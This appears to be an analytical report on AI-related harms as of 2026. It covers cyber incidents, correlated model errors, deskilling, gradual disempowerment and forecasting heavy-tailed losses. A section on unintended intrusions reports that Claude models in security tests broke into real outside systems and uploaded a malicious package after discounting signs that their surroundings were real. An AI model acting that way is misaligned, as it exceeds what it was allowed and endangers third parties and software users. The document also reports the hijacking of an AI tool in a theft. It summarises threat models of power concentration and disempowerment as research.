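*Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some of these companies blame AI for the extra work, though others in the industry disagree. Relabelling old kinds of attack as "AI" would not create that much extra work, so attacks probably did increase and AI probably contributed. Nobody yet knows whether AI caused a tenth of the increase or most of it. Comparing types of breach would help. If AI is the main cause, break-ins through weaknesses that software can find automatically should have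 grown much faster than thefts by employees.

### Intrusions that nobody intended

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Such a package can reach anyone whose software downloads it, so even a test could have started an attack that spread from a supplier to its clients. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because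 the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar incident after leaving its agents with access to the open internet. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage.

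These incidents were malfunctions made possible by human error. In February, nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. These incidents came closer to that than the known criminal attacks did, because no person chose the real systems as targets. People who use ARTEX still select their victims and supervise the attack. Testers can prevent a repeat by cutting off internet access, but companies that deploy agents for ordinary work often can't, because the work requires it.

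### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The sum is about seven times the AI-related losses the FBI counted for all of 2025.

Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was that Binance had an AI tool to hijack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

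Whether AI caused the theft depends on what the hackers would have done without the AI tool they hijacked. If they could have reached the money another way, hijacking the tool only saved them time. If it was their only way in, the theft would not have happened without AI, even if the hackers used no AI of their own. It is quite plausible that they had another way, because the FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and that theft did not depend on hijacking an AI tool. Counting the Binance theft as caused by AI would raise total AI-related losses in a year like 2025 from under $1 billion to more than $7 billion.

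### Power, water and payments

The closest thing to a public warning of an AI-assisted blackout came in August 2026, when the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies reported that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens industrial controllers, which operate pumps and other machinery at energy, water and agricultural companies. The agencies called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They described reconnaissance and preparation, and the disruption they warned of had not yet occurred. Later in the year, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

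Defenders mostly credit ordinary precautions. The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly every AI-assisted attack it has seen, and the noise the frameworks make gives defenders a chance to stop an intruder early. The FBI recommends automatically isolating compromised computers and requiring a person to approve payments. These measures are sensible but cannot be the whole explanation. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC also wants operators of critical infrastructure to invest a great deal more in security, so many of them presumably fall short of good practice.

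The attackers' motives probably matter too. Experts whom Sim and Teo interviewed think money drove most of the attacks in Japan and South Korea, and a gang can sell customer records more easily than profit from a blackout. Physical systems are also somewhat protected because staff can often run them by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, operators restored it within hours by switching equipment manually. A state at war would have more reason than a criminal gang to cause a blackout, and might also attack the manual controls and communications.

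AI cyber capabilities are still improving. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. In November the agency had predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, in NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Judging whether that prediction comes true requires a definition of such an attack. The FBI counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, so by its definition an AI-assisted theft of police records would qualify even if it caused no power cuts.

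## Harms that build up across many deployments

Some large harms, unlike cyberattacks, have no attacker for investigators to find. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to many different companies reacted to one another's sales and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. Some researchers worry that millions of individually reasonable uses of AI will together cause similar but more lasting damage that nobody chose.

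### Six types of risk

In *TASRA* (2023), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort societal-scale risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant to cause it. This gives six types:

| Type | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single person or institution | Many companies' trading programs crash a market |
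| Bigger than expected | A developer that misjudged its product's reach | Hate speech that a company generated to train a filter leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | A developer that meant to do good on a large scale | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust one another |
| Wilful indifference | A developer that puts profit first | A company carries on after its staff warn that a product harms users |
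| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | Someone adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponisation | A government | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Diffusion of responsibility is especially hard for courts and regulators to deal with, because nobody is an obvious target for a lawsuit or fine. In an invented example from Critch and Russell, scientists release a free program that answers questions about people using data that is public or for sale. Employers use it to ask whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some start stealing to get by. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and since unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people. Some of these arrests appear on social media, and the program uses that data to rate the same people as even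 riskier.

The scientists, employers and police all had understandable reasons for what they did, but together they made the predictions come true. Checking the program's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the people it flags do get arrested more often.

### Correlated failure

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year that their software fails. On average ten will fail each year, whether they all use separate systems or all share one. The pattern of failures is completely different, though:

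| | 1,000 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | 4 to 16 hospitals fail | None fail |
| Chance that all fail in a given year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | Practically zero | 90% |

If ten hospitals fail, ambulances can take patients to the others, but if all 1,000 fail together because they share a system, the patients have nowhere to go. Failing together therefore does far more damage, even if the average number of failures is the same. The shared system also looks safer than it is, because someone who watched it for ten years would probably never see it fail.

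Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so correlated failure could become more likely as models improve.

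*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that these comparisons depend on the baseline. The 33 percent figure assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong answer is a popular misconception, people answering independently would often agree on it too.

People who use several models as a check can lose much of the benefit if the models share errors. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten agents did no better than one working alone.

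Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the employers shared one model, 75 percent would get none, because every employer would pick the same people. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20 percent is not all harm. But after one rejection, an applicant whom the models misjudge is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than one who faces 20 independent readers.

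### Dependence

People who let AI do a task get less practice at it, and their employers may stop paying for the staff, paper records or older equipment that served as backup. This does no harm while the AI works, but it makes the next failure worse. Manual switching ended Ukraine's 2015 blackout only because operators still knew how to do it.

There is good evidence that AI can interfere with learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who never had AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A tutor designed to guide students through the problems largely avoided this loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a randomised experiment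 with 354 people solving fraction problems, those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

The best evidence on trained professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent during the three months after. But the study was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

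A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the period with AI and 27.2 percent after it, which is not a significant difference. Given the margin of error, their rate could still have fallen to about 23 percent. The AI hadn't helped these six doctors find more growths during its use, so they may never have come to rely on it.

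Aviation has much longer experience with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills but become worse at noticing problems, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills a person needs most when an automated system stops working.

### Competition

Organisations may give up their backups even if they understand the danger. Suppose ten banks each keep a manual backup for payments. A bank that drops its backup saves €10 million a year, but makes any general payments crisis worse, which adds €2 million a year to the expected losses of every bank, including its own. The bank is €8 million a year better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten drop their backups, each saves €10 million a year while its expected losses rise by €20 million.

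Requiring every bank to keep its backup would leave them all better off, but only if foreign competitors had to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this kind of competitive pressure as a risk amplifier because it makes other harms more likely and more severe.

Competition can also lead to correlated failure. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that each organisation may have good reason to adopt the same scoring tool, even though society can end up worse off than with less precise but independent judges. For example, an employer that picks the most accurate hiring software has no reason to consider whether its competitors picked it too.

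### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of harms that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the idea into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and unemployment. The second is that these harms will do much more damage together than separately. The third is that their combined damage could be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

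Most of the argument rests on the claim that the harms interact. Bales gives four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to respond to problems in general:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did.
- Rich people could protect themselves, which would leave the powerful with little reason to act.
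- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Suppose a government can prevent 80 percent of the damage from a crisis if it faces one at a time, but only 40 percent if it faces three at once. Three crises that could each do €100 billion of damage would then cost €60 billion in total if they came years apart, and €180 billion if they came together. These figures are invented, but real institutions also have limited capacity. The security companies that turned clients away in autumn 2026 are a small example.

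Harms can also offset one another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other kinds of damage. Bales chooses to focus on cases that go badly and aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, so the model doesn't estimate how likely one is.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Most discussion of existential risk concerns decisive risks, in which disaster comes as one abrupt event, such as an AI system seizing power. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken political and economic systems for years, until further shocks cause them to collapse. On this view, preventing any single catastrophic event would not be enough.

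### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human needs fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
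2. AI takes over much of that work, because organisations that insist on using people lose out to those that don't.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people, who also have less money and bargaining power with which to influence them.
4. The loss spreads. Companies that grow rich from AI, for example, can use their money to shape laws and public opinion.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence important outcomes, even if every AI system has done what its owner asked.

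Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, so it would be an enormous change if AI sharply reduced that share. Governments might then rely on profits from AI instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar revenue, need little tax from their citizens, and are often less responsive to them. Profits from AI could have the same effect. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so the effect probably depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

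Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would protect people's living standards but not their influence, because the state would no longer depend on the people it supported.

The argument's most extreme conclusion is that people would permanently lose their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) specifies that this requires people to have no realistic way to get it back. In a second story, Critch and Russell describe how that might happen. Automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, until they can operate without people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people rely on them for basic needs and can't shut them down without risking famine.

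### Concentration of power

A small number of people could gain the influence that most others lose. Bales expects AI to favour people who own companies and capital over those who live on wages. Most advanced models also come from a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. Rulers could also depend less on the people who carry out their orders. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition, for example, later hired fewer officers.

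Bales suggests that a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentration of power. A society that is divided, misinformed and busy with emergencies may be unable to break up a monopoly or resist a coup, and whoever gains power can then use AI to keep it. Releasing models that anyone can download makes such concentration less likely by spreading the technology more widely, but it also helps criminals.

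Kulveit and colleagues are at least as concerned that companies and governments could delegate so many decisions to AI that nobody is in charge. Rule by a small group could also lead to this, because the group would have to delegate a great deal to run a whole country and might then lose control itself.

### Whether institutions would correct themselves

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that makes them better. People who lose work or influence tend to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, and a backlash against AI played a part in the 2026 US midterms, as Chow reported. Countries also have very different laws and economies, so they are unlikely to all lose control in the same way.

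Institutions have responded quickly to some sudden, obvious failures. American regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares after the 2010 crash, and the Japanese minister called for backup warning systems after the Arcadia breach. Slow harms are easier to miss, but regulators sometimes catch those too. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which regulators now control even though it damages health in amounts too small to notice in a meal.

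Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI could weaken the institutions that make such corrections. So far there is little sign of this in democracies, where courts still rule against governments and voters still remove them. Jedlička's objection makes it look unlikely that people would gradually lose power without resisting. It is less reassuring about harm in general, because Jedlička also expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

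### What researchers have measured

These theories include few measured rates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it and methods for detecting it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking wages as a share of national income and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Statisticians already publish the first, but nobody regularly measures the second. The evidence up to December 2025 showed no effect of AI on overall employment, so step 2 of their argument had barely begun by then, if at all.

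*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual users, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 such cases in every 100 million conversations.

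Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may only mean that different people were submitting them. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases higher than average, which adds to the concern about training chatbots on user approval. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm and could rarely see what users did next. Their figures also concern individuals, and a society could lose influence over its government or economy even if every chatbot conversation were harmless.

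Researchers have measured some of the contributing factors, such as shared errors and short-term losses in learning, but not how strongly the harms reinforce one another. The polycrisis and disempowerment arguments depend mainly on how strong that reinforcement is.

### Earlier technologies

People had similar fears about earlier inventions. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be partly because people in better mental health are more likely to use the technology.

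AI might differ from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning and writing itself, whereas they mostly stored information or calculated. Margondai and colleagues consider this a hypothesis with limited support. The trial with mathematics students suggests that the tool's design matters more than whether people use AI, which fits the experience with calculators.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction between earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, and AI, which may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. AI can now complete longer tasks, which makes this more plausible for software work than it was in early 2025, though many jobs involve far more than software.

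A fault in a shared AI tutor could also give every school that uses it the same wrong lesson on the same day. The history of calculators is little reassurance about this kind of correlated failure, because a broken calculator affects only one student.

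## Why the size of a harm is hard to forecast

A faulty AI tutor could mislead one class or a million students, depending on how many schools use it, how often the fault appears and how soon a teacher notices. A forecaster has to multiply estimates like these to get the total harm, so moderate errors in each can produce a very large error in the result. For some harms, a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and the available records are too short to show how bad those events could be.

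### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Each step of the effect chain contributes at least one number. For automated phone fraud in one country over one year, the estimate could be:

people exposed × calls per person × success rate × loss per success × share not prevented

Suppose that fraudsters call 50 million people twice a year and 1 percent of the calls succeed. Each successful call leads the victim to send $1,000, and banks and police stop half of these payments. Victims would then lose $500 million a year. These figures are invented, and a real forecaster would know each of them only roughly. Even the 52 percent success rate in the 2024 experiment with an automated caller would be of little use for estimating the rate in ordinary life.

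Suppose the forecaster is 90 percent sure that each number is right to within a factor of 3 either way, so that the success rate is between 0.33 and 3 percent. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that each number follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If all five numbers were too high or all too low by a factor of 3, the result would be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Usually some of the errors cancel out, so the 90 percent range for the product is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, either way. The forecast then runs from $43 million, a minor crime problem, to $5.8 billion, more than a quarter of all the losses that Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025.

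Better information about one of the numbers doesn't help much. For example, learning the exact success rate would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. The errors may also be correlated. Fraudsters make more calls when calls work well, so someone who underestimates the success rate will probably underestimate the number of calls too. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the factor would grow from 12 to about 38. Society's response can reduce the uncertainty, because heavy losses give banks a reason to block more payments.

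The forecaster also has to choose whether to publish the median or the mean. In this example the median is $500 million, so the true total is as likely to be above that figure as below it. The mean is about $1.5 billion, because the high outcomes are much further from the median than the low ones. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of every outcome could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of three.

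### Heavy tails

The fraud estimate used a typical loss per victim, which is reasonable if most losses are of a similar size. Many harms instead have a heavy tail, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total loss. In the simplest model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds an amount *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *x* is larger than *m*. A lower α means a heavier tail, because the chance falls more slowly as *x* grows. When α is 1.2, a loss is about 16 times less likely to exceed 10*x* than to exceed *x*.

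The median loss is 2^(1/α) times the smallest loss. The mean is α/(α − 1) times the smallest loss if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise:

| Exponent | Median loss (smallest = 1) | Mean loss (smallest = 1) | Events below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 81% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 88% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | Infinite | All |

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.2, the largest 1 percent of events cause about 46 percent of the total loss. Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the mean loss, but 100 recorded events would be too few to tell the two exponents apart reliably, because the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.12.

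Real losses are finite, so when a model of losses has an infinite mean, the average in practice depends on the largest possible loss. Forecasters therefore have to judge how bad the worst case could be before they can estimate the average. For example, if the exponent is 0.8 and the smallest loss is $1 million, the mean is about $16 million when losses are capped at $1 billion and about $75 million when they are capped at $1 trillion.

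### What a mild record can show

Suppose researchers have recorded 100 events whose losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. Events more than 100 times the size of the smallest possible loss make up 40 percent of the expected loss, but there is a two in three chance that the record contains none of them.

The record of losses from general-purpose AI is also short, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and much of it concerns systems far weaker than today's. Losses from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide even to ordinary losses in 2027.

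Sceptics can fairly point out that every new technology begins with a short record and that most have not caused a catastrophe. A record of mild harm cannot rule out a disaster, but to show that a heavy tail is likely and not just possible, a forecaster needs data on the distribution of large losses.

### Whether AI losses have heavy tails

The best data cover all cyber losses, whether or not AI was involved. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, the exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) likewise found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly fitted distributions with an infinite mean.

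Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each harmed many organisations at once. They compared the events by number of victims, because insurance payments do not measure the full economic loss, and adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, a power-law exponent of roughly 0.7 to 0.85.

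The paper then extrapolates to an event 100 times larger than the largest in its data, which should be 25 to 49 times rarer. If the largest event was a once-in-five-years event, one 100 times larger should happen every 125 to 245 years. The paper's own estimate is every 206 years, with a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion. It calls this catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with other risks that insurers cover. The estimate assumes that conditions from 2020 to 2024 continue, but the data end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

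The dollar figure is less certain than the frequency. It implies that the largest event of those years cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the CrowdStrike outage, one of those events, cost tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone. So estimates of a disaster's cost can differ by a factor of ten even after it has happened. If the higher estimates are right, an event 100 times larger would cost trillions.

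The shape of the tail is also uncertain. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that breaches caused by hacking were described well by both a very heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with an upper limit and a log-normal distribution. The choice between them matters mainly for extreme events. For example, if a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2 and a minimum loss of $1 million has the same median and one-in-100 loss as a log-normal distribution, the one-in-10,000 loss is about $2.2 billion under the Pareto and about $330 million under the log-normal.

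There is much less evidence about losses that AI itself causes. Trout and colleagues see signs of "thickening tails" in a few selected cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were suing AI companies for wrongful death. The lead author works for a company that insures AI. The largest loss also tends to grow as the number of losses rises, even if the tail doesn't thicken. If the number of incidents doubles every year and the exponent stays at 1.2, the largest incident of the year will typically grow by about 80 percent a year.

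*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. Near a threshold, a small random change can push a system into a completely different state, so ordinary fluctuations occasionally produce extreme outcomes. The argument is mathematical and uses no loss data. Dependence on shared suppliers is a more concrete reason. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could affect a large part of the economy. A heavy tail is therefore a reasonable assumption for AI-enabled cyberattacks and failures of shared systems, but nobody has the loss data to test that assumption for manipulation or surveillance.

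### Counting incidents

Researchers have so little data on losses that they often count incidents instead. The AI Incident Database depends on people to submit news articles, court filings and other reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated alternative, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated events.

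Two databases of AI incidents give very different totals. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Part of the difference is double counting, because the OECD monitor may treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event. Its definition of a hazard is also very broad. In December 2026 it listed Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction as a hazard.

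Neither total measures the size of the harm. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database featured a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. It also featured a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software and took about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. The database counts each as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies told their investors, but could not establish whether the incidents that companies left out had cost them anything.

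### Under-reporting and press attention

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, only 1.6 percent are included. If 60 percent pass each one instead, the number included triples, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

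Press attention affects several of these filters at once. Journalists prefer dramatic, novel events with an identifiable victim, and both databases draw heavily on English-language news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Such harms could build up across a whole society.

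Incident data also depend on how people collect them. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database stopped looking for further reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In 2026 the database gained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes the cluster to a deliberate search of local reporting and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

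Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check the incident counts, because California requires companies to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used the incident counts and the collision reports separately to judge whether the problem was growing, declining or in another phase. The two sources agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the incident reports did better than the statistical method, so the reports contain useful information that is missing from the counts.

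Counts can also rise while a technology becomes safer to use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbots encouraged these or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
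| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell while the total harm grew, though by less than the sixfold rise in database entries. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. Allowing for this kind of uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

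### A projection for 2030

In January 2026, researchers published a statistical model projecting that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. They assumed that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, allowed that rate to change in 2021, and gave recent years more weight. The median projection for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90 percent range of about 1,250 to 2,500.

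The headline multiple depends on the starting point. It compares the projection for 2030 with the 215 incidents counted in 2024. If the starting point is instead the model's projection of 302 incidents for 2025, the increase is 4 to 8 times.

The researchers tested the model by having it predict past years from earlier data. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022 (the actual count was 98), 120 for 2023 (149) and 204 for 2024 (215). The average error of 11 percent is respectable, though all three predictions were too low. The researchers then adjusted the width of the model's ranges until all three years fell inside them. Three outcomes are far too few to show that a 90 percent range is well calibrated, and accuracy one year ahead is weak evidence of accuracy five years ahead. The model also does not allow any category of incident to decline, so it could not have predicted a fall.

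Events since then give a first test. TechRound reports a count of 346 incidents for 2025, which is 15 percent above the projected 302. For 2026 the median projection was 438. The database numbers its incidents in the order in which editors add them, so the numbers in roundups by Atherton and on the database's front page show how quickly it is growing:

| Period | Incidents added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
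| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Editors added 467 incidents between February and mid-November 2026, already more than the 438 projected for the year. But the projection covers only incidents that happened in 2026, and many of the additions are older. Of the first 122 incidents added between May and July, only 72 have a 2026 date. If that share holds for the whole period, about 275 of the 467 happened in 2026, which is well below the projection, though editors will keep adding incidents from 2026 for years.

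We would learn little about harm even from a perfect forecast of the incident count. The researchers stress that they predicted recorded incidents, and they note that one person had compiled half of the reports in the database. If that person stopped compiling reports, the count could fall while the harm grew.

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, because incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Total harm can also grow while the rate falls, and if losses have a heavy tail, the total may depend more on one extreme incident than on thousands of ordinary ones.

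### How much of a harm AI causes

A forecaster with a perfect record of losses would still have to work out how much of the total is due to AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines the incremental loss as the loss with AI minus the loss that would have occurred without it. If fraudsters use AI to steal $10 billion but would have stolen $8 billion without it, the incremental loss is $2 billion, not the full $10 billion. If AI also helps banks stop $3 billion of other fraud, the incremental loss is −$1 billion.

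Nobody can observe what losses would have been without AI, so they have to be estimated. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. If losses would otherwise have stayed the same, AI could be responsible for as much as $4.3 billion. If they would otherwise have grown by 21 percent, as they did in 2023, losses were about $0.8 billion higher than expected. If they would have grown by 33 percent, as in 2024, losses were $1.1 billion lower than expected. Each of these baselines is defensible, and the last two already include whatever AI contributed in earlier years.

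As more people use AI, more incidents will also involve it by coincidence. Several incidents added to the database in mid-2026 concern violent crimes whose suspects had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. If a third of adults use a chatbot regularly, roughly a third of offenders will too, even if chatbots have no influence on crime. A suspect who asked a chatbot for practical advice might otherwise have found the same advice with a search engine. Chatbots may still have contributed to some of these crimes, but a suspect's chatbot use is weak evidence of that.

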